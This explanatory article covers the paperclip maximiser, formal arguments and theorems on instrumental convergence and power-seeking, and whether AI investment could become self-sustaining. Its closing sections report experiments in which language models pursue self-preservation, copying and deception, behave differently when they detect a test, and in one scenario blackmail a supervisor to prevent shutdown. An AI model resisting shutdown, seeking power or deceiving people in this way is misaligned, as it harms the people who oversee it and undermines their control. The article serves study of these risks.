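# The paperclip maximiser and whether AI investment can become a self-sustaining loop

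## The paperclip story and the comparison with AI investment

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Because the machine is far more capable than any human, it eventually turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the story its best-known form in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), and it has become the standard illustration of how a machine could do enormous harm without malice. Some writers now apply it to the AI industry itself, which spends ever larger sums on building AI and uses some of that AI to build more.

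### Bostrom's story and its forerunners

Bostrom's short paper, which he calls a "cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas", mentions paperclips twice. Its subject is superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Paperclips first appear in a list of ways such an intellect would differ from ordinary technology. Bostrom argues that its motives need not resemble human ones. It might want only to serve humanity and feel no urge to rebel, or it might equally have some arbitrary sole goal, such as making paperclips, and resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal. Later he describes how such a goal could arise by accident. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine "starts transforming first all of earth and then increasing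 portions of space" into places for making paperclips.

Between the two passages, Bostrom explains why the machine would not give up its goal. An agent judges every option, including changing its own goals, by the goals it has now. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can foresee that changing that goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps it. Bostrom draws the hopeful conclusion that a machine that starts out friendly will stay friendly. He adds that humans have competing drives and may have no identifiable top goal, in which case the argument need not apply to them. The same doubt applies to using the story to describe an industry.

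Bostrom meant the story to show that great intelligence does not bring good values with it, so the choice of a top goal matters a great deal. He did not intend it as a forecast, and stressed in 2014 that he did not think the paperclip scenario, as such, would necessarily happen. In the 2003 paper, he concluded that building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, would probably minimise the overall risk, because it could help against other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

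Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had used the same image in a March 2003 post to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technological futurists. GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, an entry in a community reference work, credits him with the first mention. It explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because they stir none of the feelings that curing cancer or winning a war would. Yudkowsky has since said that he had in mind an accident in which the builders gave the machine some other goal, and its internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to humans. Most readers suppose instead that somebody told the machine to make paperclips. More careful instructions would prevent that accident but might do nothing about the one Yudkowsky had in mind.

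In an early thread on SL4, another mailing list, one participant raises a common objection to the story, suggesting that a machine that thought about what paperclips are for might switch to plastic, then to report covers, and then give up on paper and make magnetic media. The reply is, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would have no reason to consider what they are for.

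Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, seems to have had the idea at least a decade earlier. In the version in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, takes over the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The evidence that the scenario began with Minsky is thin. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that it "possibly originates" with him. But Longterm Wiki reproduces a recollection by his doctoral student Eric Drexler of a conversation in about 1990, in which Minsky remarked that an infant learns language as a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that a machine with a very different task might likewise adopt the subgoal of converting the universe's resources into computers.

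### The proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Lean's own checker and four independently written ones accepted the proof within two days, and that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in it. An AI has now done most of what Minsky's machine was meant to do, without taking over the world's computers.

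This is little evidence about whether Minsky was right. In his scenario, a machine takes more computers if it wants the proof above all else, finds its own computers inadequate and is able to take more. None of those conditions clearly held. Alpöge chose the problem and steered the work, rather than leaving an agent alone with a theorem and free to act. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length his statement, in which he says that he guided the pair of them to the right setting and that Claude then far outpaced him. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes the method as "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model.

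The proof shows that proving the Riemann hypothesis did not require a planet's worth of machinery, but how much it did require is unknown. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) objects that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing he used, and argues that the amount is central to understanding how the proof was possible. If that is right, the proof used a great deal of computing, which was available because a company had already gathered it for its own reasons.

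The episode is also a sign of what AI can do. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts how the version of Minsky's scenario in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where the machine turns the solar system into computers, had helped to make the hypothesis a symbol. Yudkowsky responded to the news by arguing that the methods behind the proof should extend to anything that can be definitely tested, including how to "make AI better at making AI". Williams accepts that this is possible, but also that the ability may not reach far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. In either case, the proof is evidence about AI's ability, while Minsky's scenario also depends on the machine's goals.

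### Goals and optimisers

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps to reach something else. For a woman who loves sailing and is saving up for a boat, sailing is the final goal and saving is instrumental. If someone gave her a boat, she would have no further reason to save, but she would still want to sail.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. Someone who hopes to found a monastery and someone who hopes to open a casino both want money, good health and a bank willing to lend, because these help with almost any plan. The same reasoning has a grim result in an exchange published by Econlib (2016), where a paperclip maximiser "doesn't hate you but you're made out of atoms", and it could make more paperclips by using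 those atoms than by leaving you alive.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any final goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence. A brilliant lawyer may care most about collecting beer mats, and so may a mediocre one, so you can infer little about people's goals from how clever they are. The thesis is about which minds are possible and leaves open which ones developers are likely to build.

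People use the word "optimiser" loosely. GreaterWrong defines it as "a highly intelligent agent", but in a broader sense it is any system, intelligent or not, that moves towards a narrow set of outcomes from many starting points and returns to that course when disturbed. For example, central heating with a thermostat brings a cold room to 20 degrees whether the room starts at 5 or at 15, and does so again if somebody opens a window for ten minutes. An avalanche grows and consumes whatever lies in its path, but it is not an optimiser in any interesting sense, because it does not return to its original course if a wall turns it aside.

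### The comparison with the AI industry

In the comparison, people and companies take the place of the machine. They turn money, electricity, land and chips into AI, and that AI gives them a reason, and perhaps a means, to build more. The essayist Nicholas Carr, among others, has drawn this parallel.

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, such as a baker's oven but not the flour. For an AI company, these assets are mainly data centres and the chips inside them. A hyperscaler is one of the few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that build most AI data centres.

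Bostrom's paper says that corporations are not superintelligences, because they are not integrated enough to count as intellects and perform much worse than a single person in many fields. The comparison therefore gives no reason to credit the AI industry with the paperclip machine's foresight. It could still hold in other respects, because something can be an optimiser without having an intellect, as a thermostat is.

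The comparison runs together three questions that have separate answers:

- Feedback: does building AI make the next round of building cheaper, better or easier to fund?
- Closure: could the building go on without buyers and funds from outside the AI industry?
- Direction: is expansion itself what the process aims at, and does the process return to it when disturbed?

The paperclip machine makes three properties easy to confuse because it comes close to having all of them. In GreaterWrong's telling, it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, which is feedback. It has no customers to please or lenders to repay, and it resists anyone who tries to divert it. A real enterprise can have any one of these properties without the others, as a bakery shows.

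Suppose an oven costs £20,000 and brings in £5,000 a year after all expenses. A baker with one oven who reinvests every penny can buy a second after four years. Two ovens earn £10,000 a year, so the third comes two years later, and the fourth sixteen months after that. This is feedback, because each oven shortens the wait for the next. But there is no closure, because every pound comes from townspeople who want bread. If the town can eat only what three ovens bake, the fourth earns nothing and the expansion stops. The expansion need not have a direction either, since the baker may want a comfortable retirement and be happy to sell up after the third oven.

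A monastery that grows its own wheat, eats its own bread and mends its own oven has closure, or nearly so, and could carry on if the nearby town disappeared. But this year's baking does not make next year's oven larger, and the monks do not want a larger one.

Direction can also occur without a self-sustaining loop. An heir might be determined to own the biggest bakery in the country and spend his inheritance on ovens that lose money. When one burns down, he builds two, and when the bank refuses him a loan, he sells his house. He is clearly trying to expand, but each oven leaves him with less to spend on the next, and the bakery closes when the money runs out.

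### What evidence bears on each question

Feedback can be technical, when AI speeds up the work of building AI, or financial, when sales of AI help to pay for the next data centre. Either can happen without the other. For example, a laboratory could find that AI makes its research much faster while competition drives down the price of everything it sells. Evidence on technical feedback comes from measurements of how much of the work of building AI is now done by AI, and growth models show how strong the effect must be before growth speeds up. Evidence on financial feedback comes from company accounts.

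The main evidence on closure comes from financial records, which need to be checked for who ultimately pays. This takes care because money can travel in a circle. If a chip maker invests in a customer and the customer spends the investment on chips, the chip maker records a sale even though no outside buyer has appeared. Models of investment booms help show how long spending can run on expectations before outside buyers are needed. Closure also has a physical side. An industry that needed nobody else would have to make its own chips, build its own power stations and do its own repairs, and growth models of machines that build machines cover that case.

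Direction is the hardest of the three to get evidence on. Theorems about instrumental goals, and experiments with AI agents, concern agents that have been given goals, so they apply to companies only as far as companies resemble such agents. Past booms and the market fall of November 2026 give more direct evidence, because they are disturbances after which one can check whether building resumed, and why. Even a quick recovery would not be enough by itself. The ordinary baker might also rebuild after a fire, because ovens make money, and by the logic of instrumental convergence, a company that seeks only profit will often look just like one that seeks only growth. The two behave differently when expansion stops being profitable, or when investors expect it to stop, so those cases can show which of them the AI industry resembles.

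## Arguments and theorems about instrumental goals

The paperclip story depends on instrumental convergence. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to turn this idea into an argument with explicit premises, and later into theorems. Few people dispute the theorems, but there is disagreement about how much they imply about machines that anyone is likely to build.

### The informal argument

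In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argues that a machine with a harmless goal could still behave harmfully. He starts with a system that chooses whatever it expects to serve its goal best, and derives several tendencies that he calls drives. Suppose a machine's only goal is to keep the streets of one town clean. It can't clean if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to protect itself. It also has a reason to protect its goal, as Bostrom's paperclip machine does. It has a reason to improve itself, because it could plan better routes if it were cleverer. And it has a reason to acquire electricity, money and brooms, because it could clean more with more of them.

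Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its general form. He added better technology to the list and combined the argument with the orthogonality thesis. Even if you cannot tell from a machine's intelligence what it ultimately wants, you may be able to predict what it will want along the way. Fully spelled out, the argument for danger has four steps:

1. The machine has a final goal and does what it expects will serve that goal best.
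2. For nearly any final goal, it would help to survive, keep the same goal, become more able and have more resources.
3. So the machine will try to do these things.
4. It will try hard enough to do terrible harm to people who are in its way or who own something it could use.

There are exceptions to the claim that these things help with nearly any goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of a machine that wants to use as few resources as possible, and a machine that destroys itself so that a stronger one with the same goal can act freely. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) makes the broader objection that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goal. Most of the criticism, however, concerns the later steps, from what would help a machine to what it will do, and from there to disaster.

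### Goals that can be finished

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing advanced technology would delay the delivery, but the agent has a reason to avoid a fatal accident on the way. So even a small goal can give an agent a reason to preserve itself until the job is done. Taking every available resource, however, makes sense only if more resources would always help achieve the goal.

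The economist Joshua Gans (2017) states this condition exactly in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. In his model, a machine stronger than everyone else takes all the resources in the world if it would still gain from the last unit after taking all the others. If it would stop gaining before that point, it leaves some resources for people.

Bostrom answers, and Gans repeats, that a goal that looks finite may have no end in practice. A machine that has to make a million paperclips can never be certain that it has counted them correctly. Suppose it is 99% sure after one count, and each recount halves the remaining doubt. After ten recounts the doubt is about one in 100,000, and an eleventh would reduce it further. A machine whose only goal is to maximise its chance of success would keep counting, and might turn a great deal of matter into better counting equipment.

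That argument assumes that the machine maximises its chance of success. A machine instructed to stop once it was 99% sure of success would stop after the first count. A machine that also had the goal of limiting its electricity bill would stop once another recount cost more than it was worth. The danger therefore comes from goals with no upper limit, and from goals for which a machine pursues even the smallest gain in its chance of success because it has no other goal to weigh against them.

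Stuart Russell has proposed a different remedy, which is to give the machine the goal of doing what people want but leave it uncertain about what that is. Gans describes a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues in which such a machine may let a person keep control of its off switch, because the person sometimes has information the machine lacks.

Suppose the machine has a plan with an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average (8 minus 4). If the machine waits for her decision, and she can always tell a good plan from a bad one, she blocks any bad plan and the average rises to 8. So the machine's own goal gives it a reason to keep the switch working. That reason weakens as the machine becomes more certain of the plan's value, or if its owner makes mistakes. If she wrongly blocks half of the good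 plans, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting at once.

Gans points out that the machine defers because it wants what its owner wants, so the model amounts to the claim that there is no control problem when there is no conflict of interest. A paperclip maximiser is certain of its goal and has no reason to ask. Russell's proposal therefore weakens the argument only when developers succeed in building a machine this way, and does nothing about a machine that ends up with a fixed goal by accident.

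### A theorem about options

Proving anything about "a wide range of final goals" requires a way to count goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) did this with a standard model from computer science, the Markov decision process. In this model, the world has a finite number of states. In each state, the agent chooses an action that takes it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function, which gives every state a number, represents the final goal. A discount rate sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats.

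Suppose an agent can go left to a single end state, A, where it would stay for ever, or go right and choose among three such states, B, C and D. It cares only about the reward in the state where it ends up. We do not know its goal, so we draw each of the four rewards independently from the same distribution, say evenly between 0 and 1. Each state then has a one-in-four chance of getting the highest reward, so going right is best three times in four. If there were 99 states on the right, going right would be best 99 times in 100.

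Once this agent has a goal, it heads for the state that best satisfies that goal. That state is more often on the right because more of the states are there, not because the agent values options for their own sake.

Turner and colleagues do not need to assume that rewards are drawn at random. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to A in six of these and to a state on the right in the other eighteen, so three times as many assignments favour going right. The general theorem covers any two actions where the possibilities that follow one include a relabelled copy of the possibilities that follow the other, provided that the agent cannot reach either set by a different route. For any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The theorem does not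 guarantee the three-to-one margin seen in this example.

They also give a definition of power, as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals from where it is:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $R(s)$ is its reward, $V^*_R(s)$ is the total discounted reward an optimal agent would collect starting there, $\gamma$ is the discount rate, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ excludes the current state's reward, and the fraction converts the total into an average per step. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the power of A is 1/2, the average of a single draw. The power of the junction leading to B, C and D is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

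The result matters for safety because a machine that is off stays in one state for ever, like A, while a running machine can usually reach many others. So for most reward functions, an optimal agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on one final screen, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of situations. So staying alive is best under most reward functions that assign rewards to screens, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real score.

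The theorem assumes an optimal agent, a finite world and full knowledge of the current state. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent is very patient, because an agent that cared only about the next step would have no reason to prefer the side with more end states. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Turner and colleagues also show that more power is not always worth having. Suppose a traveller can go straight to a junction between two resorts, or stop first at an inn, where she can either stay for good or carry on to the junction. The inn leaves three places open to her and the junction only two, but stopping at the inn just delays her unless she likes it best of the three. If she is equally likely to prefer any of them, the chance of that is one in three, the same as in an example Turner and colleagues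 give.

### Goals drawn at random

Gallow also supposes that a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, has goals drawn at random, and asks which choices this makes more likely. He first distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve many of his goals, but he is very unlikely to pursue it, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people answer that acquiring resources would have very little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent does not want, so this answer assumes something about Sia's desires, which we should not do under the orthogonality thesis.

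In Gallow's model, every possible history of the world gets a random value. The values are independent, have the same average and are as likely to fall a given distance above it as below. Sia is therefore equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, however different their effects on humanity. When Sia has three or more actions to choose from, some can still be more likely to be chosen than others, and Gallow finds three such biases.

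One bias is towards actions that leave less to chance. If an action has a certain outcome, its value to Sia is the value of a single history, which may be very high or very low. An action with two equally likely outcomes is worth the average of their values, which tends to lie nearer the middle. If the values follow a bell curve, the spread for the uncertain action is about 71% as wide as for the certain one. The certain action is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst of several. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's examples with three actions, the chances of Sia choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

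Sia also tends to keep its goals. Suppose it can either keep them and choose later between two prizes, or adopt new goals that will certainly make it take the first prize. Keeping its goals lets it choose the better of two histories, while changing them leaves it only one. If the values of all three histories come from the same distribution, keeping its goals is the better option two times in three, by the same reasoning as at the fork. This supports including goal preservation on Bostrom's list.

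The last bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. If Sia sees a different prize each day for ten days and the game ends when it takes one, it will probably let the first prize go, because there is a nine in ten chance that a later one is better.

Here Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues about the mathematics but doubts that having more choices means having more power, or even surviving. In one example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so the bias favours playing. Killing everyone might also leave Sia with fewer choices to make, since other agents force decisions on it. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false, and that its true parts do not make catastrophe the default outcome.

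The best reply came from a reader of *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of Gallow's paper that he posted online. Gallow's equal odds apply to any two complete plans, but the convergence thesis is about how most good plans begin. Suppose each ordinary action can change some quantity by 0.01, but an agent that first improves its technology can change it by 0.1 per action. An agent that wants a change of 5 units needs either 500 ordinary actions, or one improvement and 50 stronger actions. Even if a random agent is equally likely to prefer either of two particular plans, the best plan for most goals could still begin with the improvement.

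Gallow answered that there may well be more plans of this kind, but that they also leave more to chance, and he had no idea which effect would be larger. The reader then proposed a completely predictable world in which the improvement does not change the number of available actions, so neither effect applies. The reader has the better argument here, because an early investment that makes every later action stronger is useful for many goals, and comparing complete plans two at a time will not show this.

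Another comment, which counts against both sides, is that Gallow treats the values of different histories as independent, although an agent will usually value similar histories similarly. If B, C and D are so alike that every agent values them equally, the fork offers two distinct outcomes, and going right is best only half the time. The three-in-four figure therefore depends on a judgement about which outcomes count as different.

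### When power predicts behaviour

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis against Gallow and an earlier paper by David Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The agents in his model follow a branching series of choices and chance events to a final outcome, and choose the option with the highest average value. His few assumptions about their goals are that no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, that no pattern of preferences is impossible, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything.

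Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can bring about. If one position lets an agent do everything that another does and at least one thing more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If that position also lets the agent improve its chances whatever it wants, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Money, energy and compute may come close to offering this, though Tarsney admits that the claim involves quite a bit of idealisation. Survival also fits well, because an agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and so get whatever would have happened if it had died.

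Real choices usually mean giving up some possibilities to gain others, and then which position gives more power can depend on the agent's goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first position lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the other three will choose the first position, because the second would leave a 1/6 chance of the bad outcome. An agent that cares about just one outcome will choose the second position, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown in this way.

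Even an extra option can leave agents' choices unchanged. Suppose one choice gives a 1/2 chance of a red prize, 1/3 of a blue one and 1/6 of nothing. The other gives the same odds with red and blue swapped, plus an option to raise the chance of blue further. If getting nothing is the worst outcome, agents that prefer red will take the first choice and agents that prefer blue will take the second. The extra option appeals only to agents that would have taken the second choice without it.

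Tarsney thinks convergence does predict behaviour near absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of the kind he describes would prefer any other position to absolute power, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. But future AI agents might live in a crowded world like ours, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for such power, and where seeking power is risky and rules out, for example, a quiet private life. Convergence would then be of little use in predicting what they would do.

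Someone worried about AI can accept all this and reply that they were always worried about agents within reach of near-absolute power. Tarsney says that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. The reply is strong if such an agent has a good chance of success, but weaker if success is unlikely and failure would leave the agent much worse off. Tarsney leaves open how often a random agent would seek power under those conditions. He also leaves open when one agent's power comes at the expense of another's. It need not, since if several friends are ordering a pizza and each will go along with whatever anyone suggests, they all have absolute power over the toppings.

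### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks how strong the instrumental convergence thesis must be to support the argument that artificial agents threaten humanity with extinction or permanent disempowerment. The argument requires that many agents would seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. This is a stronger claim than that power would help with many goals, or that many agents would seek some of it. Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Defenders need to show that artificial agents would lack any such restraint.

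The usual informal argument is that developers will produce misaligned agents, meaning agents with goals people would not want them to have. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees, and that an agent that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but no threat to anyone. There are real examples of training going wrong, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when its trainers wanted it to open chests, but he argues that they involve very simple systems. Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this idea to the language model GPT-4o, which refused and gave the correct moral reasons.

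The best reply is that a machine can understand what people want without caring about it. Under the orthogonality thesis, it could explain why causing the tumours would be wrong and still have a goal that they served. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that the model interpreted the instruction sensibly, but much weaker evidence about what a far more capable agent would do with a real chance of power.

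Thorstad then objects that the theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown, which makes a dangerous agent harder to stop but does not make an agent dangerous. Power in Turner's sense is also compatible with any goal. An agent could seek it to save the whales, for example. A defender can reply that other people usually want some of the same resources, so a very powerful agent with a slightly different goal would leave them with less. That is plausible, but it is an additional premise, and Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

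His most ingenious objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. He replaces the single off state with a huge network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does nothing harmful. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of the rewards favour entering it. Either we could make machines safe by giving them a Dreamland, or a clever agent would see that all those states are much the same and ignore how many there are. In the second case, we should not infer much from shutdown being only one state either.

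A defender could reply that useful machines will have goals about the outside world, which depend on much finer differences between states of the world than between dreams. Counting only the differences that matter to such goals would restore the original result. This is a good reply, but it relies on an assumption about machines' goals, and much of the theorem's appeal was that it seemed to need few such assumptions.

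Thorstad also questions whether we can learn anything about an agent by rearranging its values. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Only six of the 24 possible arrangements give helping the highest value. It does not follow that he could easily have been a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list would not make that more likely, because people do not get their values by having them shuffled, and neither do AIs that developers train.

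Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They accept that designers try to choose good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney adds that if agents tend to seek power by default, it is at least hard to be very confident, before releasing one, that training has removed the tendency. A developer with a powerful enough agent might not get a second chance, so even a small failure rate would matter. But that rate depends on training, which the theorem does not cover. Thorstad is right that neither argument establishes the strong claim by itself, though he does not show that the claim is false.

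### A machine that cannot control its successor

The arguments so far mostly assume that a machine can gain power if it wants to. Gans models how it would do so in a "jungle" economy, where the strong take from the weak instead of trading with them. People differ in strength, each owns some resources, and the machine can spend resources to become stronger. Suppose the people at each level of strength hold 3 units of resources in total, and the machine must spend 2 units to reach each level. It gains 1 unit per level, so it continues to the top and takes everything. If each level required 4 units, it would never start. The machine also begins with nothing, so its first step must require no resources.

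Gans then assumes that a machine can improve itself only by switching on other machines with more specialised goals, and that to gain power it needs a machine that specialises in gaining power. Such a specialist would have a different goal from the paperclip machine, would become stronger than it and would have a use for its resources. People lose control of the paperclip machine under the same conditions. The paperclip machine can foresee that switching on the specialist would leave it with no paperclips, so it does not switch it on. It will still build research machines, because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them. Without the specialist, it has to get what it needs by trade, which leaves people no worse off than if it did not exist.

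An obvious objection is that the paperclip machine could build a specialist whose goal is to gather power, hand it over and stop. Gans replies that the specialist could never be sure it had gathered enough, so it would keep going. This is Bostrom's argument about the million paperclips, and it has the same weakness. If a machine can give its successor a goal with a reliable stopping point, it can build the specialist safely. People could perhaps give the paperclip machine such a goal too, but even if they failed, a superintelligence might succeed.

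The more serious objection is that a machine might improve itself directly and keep its original goal, without creating a separate agent. Gans says his paper cannot settle whether this is possible, and that if it is, the takeover scenario returns. His result also requires a machine wise enough to foresee the danger. In the paperclip story, people switch on a machine they cannot control, and a machine with no more foresight than they had could make the same mistake.

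*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives another economic reason why production might stop. As paperclips use up the environment, other agents gain more from stopping production than the maker gains from continuing. A market mechanism that chooses the outcome with the highest total value to all agents would then halt production. But this works only if the paperclip maker has to obey the mechanism, and a machine at the top of Gans's ladder would not have to.

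### From ideal agents to real systems

An optimal agent can do things that no real agent could. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They describe a junction with an astronomically large number of actions, where two actions each lead to a different destination and all the rest lead to a third. An optimal agent can reach all three, but a learning agent that tries actions at random will almost certainly never find the first two. The learning agent would do better at a junction with two destinations that are easy to reach. Turner and colleagues suggest measuring a real agent's power by the best policy it knows, so that its power grows as it learns.

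It is harder to say which goals real systems are likely to have. One commenter on Gallow's draft argued that the only non-arbitrary way to weight possible goals is by how often actual training produces them. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár have extended the theorem towards trained agents, but Tarsney notes that such theorems still depend on fairly specific assumptions about the agent's goals and the situations it faces. Much of the debate also depends on the assumption that AI systems have goals and pursue them consistently, which may not be true of every system.

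Turner and colleagues show that in some environments a tendency to seek power follows from the range of available options alone, even in an agent with no instincts. This answers the common criticism that people who fear power-seeking machines are projecting human instincts onto them. Turner and colleagues caution that their theorems do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Gallow recommends careful empirical work on what AI systems are likely to want, and whether they want anything at all.

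## Experiments with AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments of the kind Gallow recommends. They give a language model, the sort of system behind a chatbot, a task and an opportunity to go beyond it, then see whether it tries to survive or gather resources without being asked. In some experiments the model only writes an answer, while in others it is an agent that can also act, for example by sending emails or running commands on a computer. These experiments can show how well the paperclip story describes AI systems, but they don't test whether AI investment can become self-sustaining.

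### Written answers

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by Yufei He and colleagues, contains 76 tasks that give a model chances to evade shutdown, run copies of itself, hack into computers, hide unwanted behaviour, deceive people or pretend to share their values. A second model then judges whether the first model's written answer shows an instrumental goal that nobody requested.

The UK AI Security Institute's version of the test, *InstrumentalEval*, found such goals in 54% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rate was 95% for tasks about shutdown and 85% for those about copying, but only 10% for hacking and zero for deception. No group has more than 20 tasks, and GPT-4o judged its own answers. With He and colleagues' original code, the rate for pretending to share people's values was 64% instead of 36%, a difference of only three answers.

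Some of the tasks come close to asking for the behaviour they test for. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, reproduce one in which the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt asks the model to describe its plans, including any steps that people might not notice immediately, and whether it would consider subtle approaches, so a model that proposes something sly may just be answering the question.

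The answers also change easily. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added a short instruction to each task. The Chinese model Qwen3-30B showed instrumental goals in 82% of its answers when told to put finishing the job first and keep control of the resources needed for it, but in only 3% when told to be open and accept human overrides. In this respect it differs from a paperclip maximiser, which would not abandon its plans when instructed to.

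He and colleagues wanted to know whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, makes such answers more common. It might, because a model that learns to get results could also learn that survival and resources help. Alparslan and colleagues tested this by giving the same 76 tasks to 16 versions of one small model, OLMo-3-7B, from successive stages of its training. The rate of such answers was 25% after the model had learned from example answers. It rose to 38% after training on which of two answers is better, and to 46% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and coding. By the end of training, it had fallen to 12%. In a larger version of the model, the rate fell from 36% after the example answers to 22% at the end.

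Rewarding this model for results did not make it steadily more inclined to seek power, perhaps because gathering resources does little to help solve a maths problem. But the figures depend heavily on the judge. A second judge agreed with the first on 75% of answers after the example-answer stage and 88% at the end, which are exactly the shares that the first judge had rated harmless. At both stages, the average gap between the two judges' scores also equals the first judge's average score. Both matches would occur if the second judge had rated every answer harmless. If so, the steep fall in power-seeking appears only in the first judge's scores, and people would need to read the answers to settle which judge was right.

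A model may also behave differently if it detects a possible test. *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals*, an unfinished draft from May 2026, applies He and colleagues' tasks to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate was 78% when the prompt told the model to proceed "without hesitation or qualification", and 40% when it gave the model a realistic job as an assistant at a financial company. But the model's output mentioned a possible test or hypothetical scenario in 42% of the realistic runs, compared with fewer than 1% of the others. The lower rate may therefore be due to test detection as much as to better behaviour.

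### Blackmail

Experiments with agents avoid some of these problems, because researchers can observe what the agent does. The best known is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that models from across the industry took harmful actions in the earlier study's fictional scenarios, which involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Thorstad (2026) describes the blackmail scenario in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Claude 4, Anthropic's model at the time, had access to emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5pm. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

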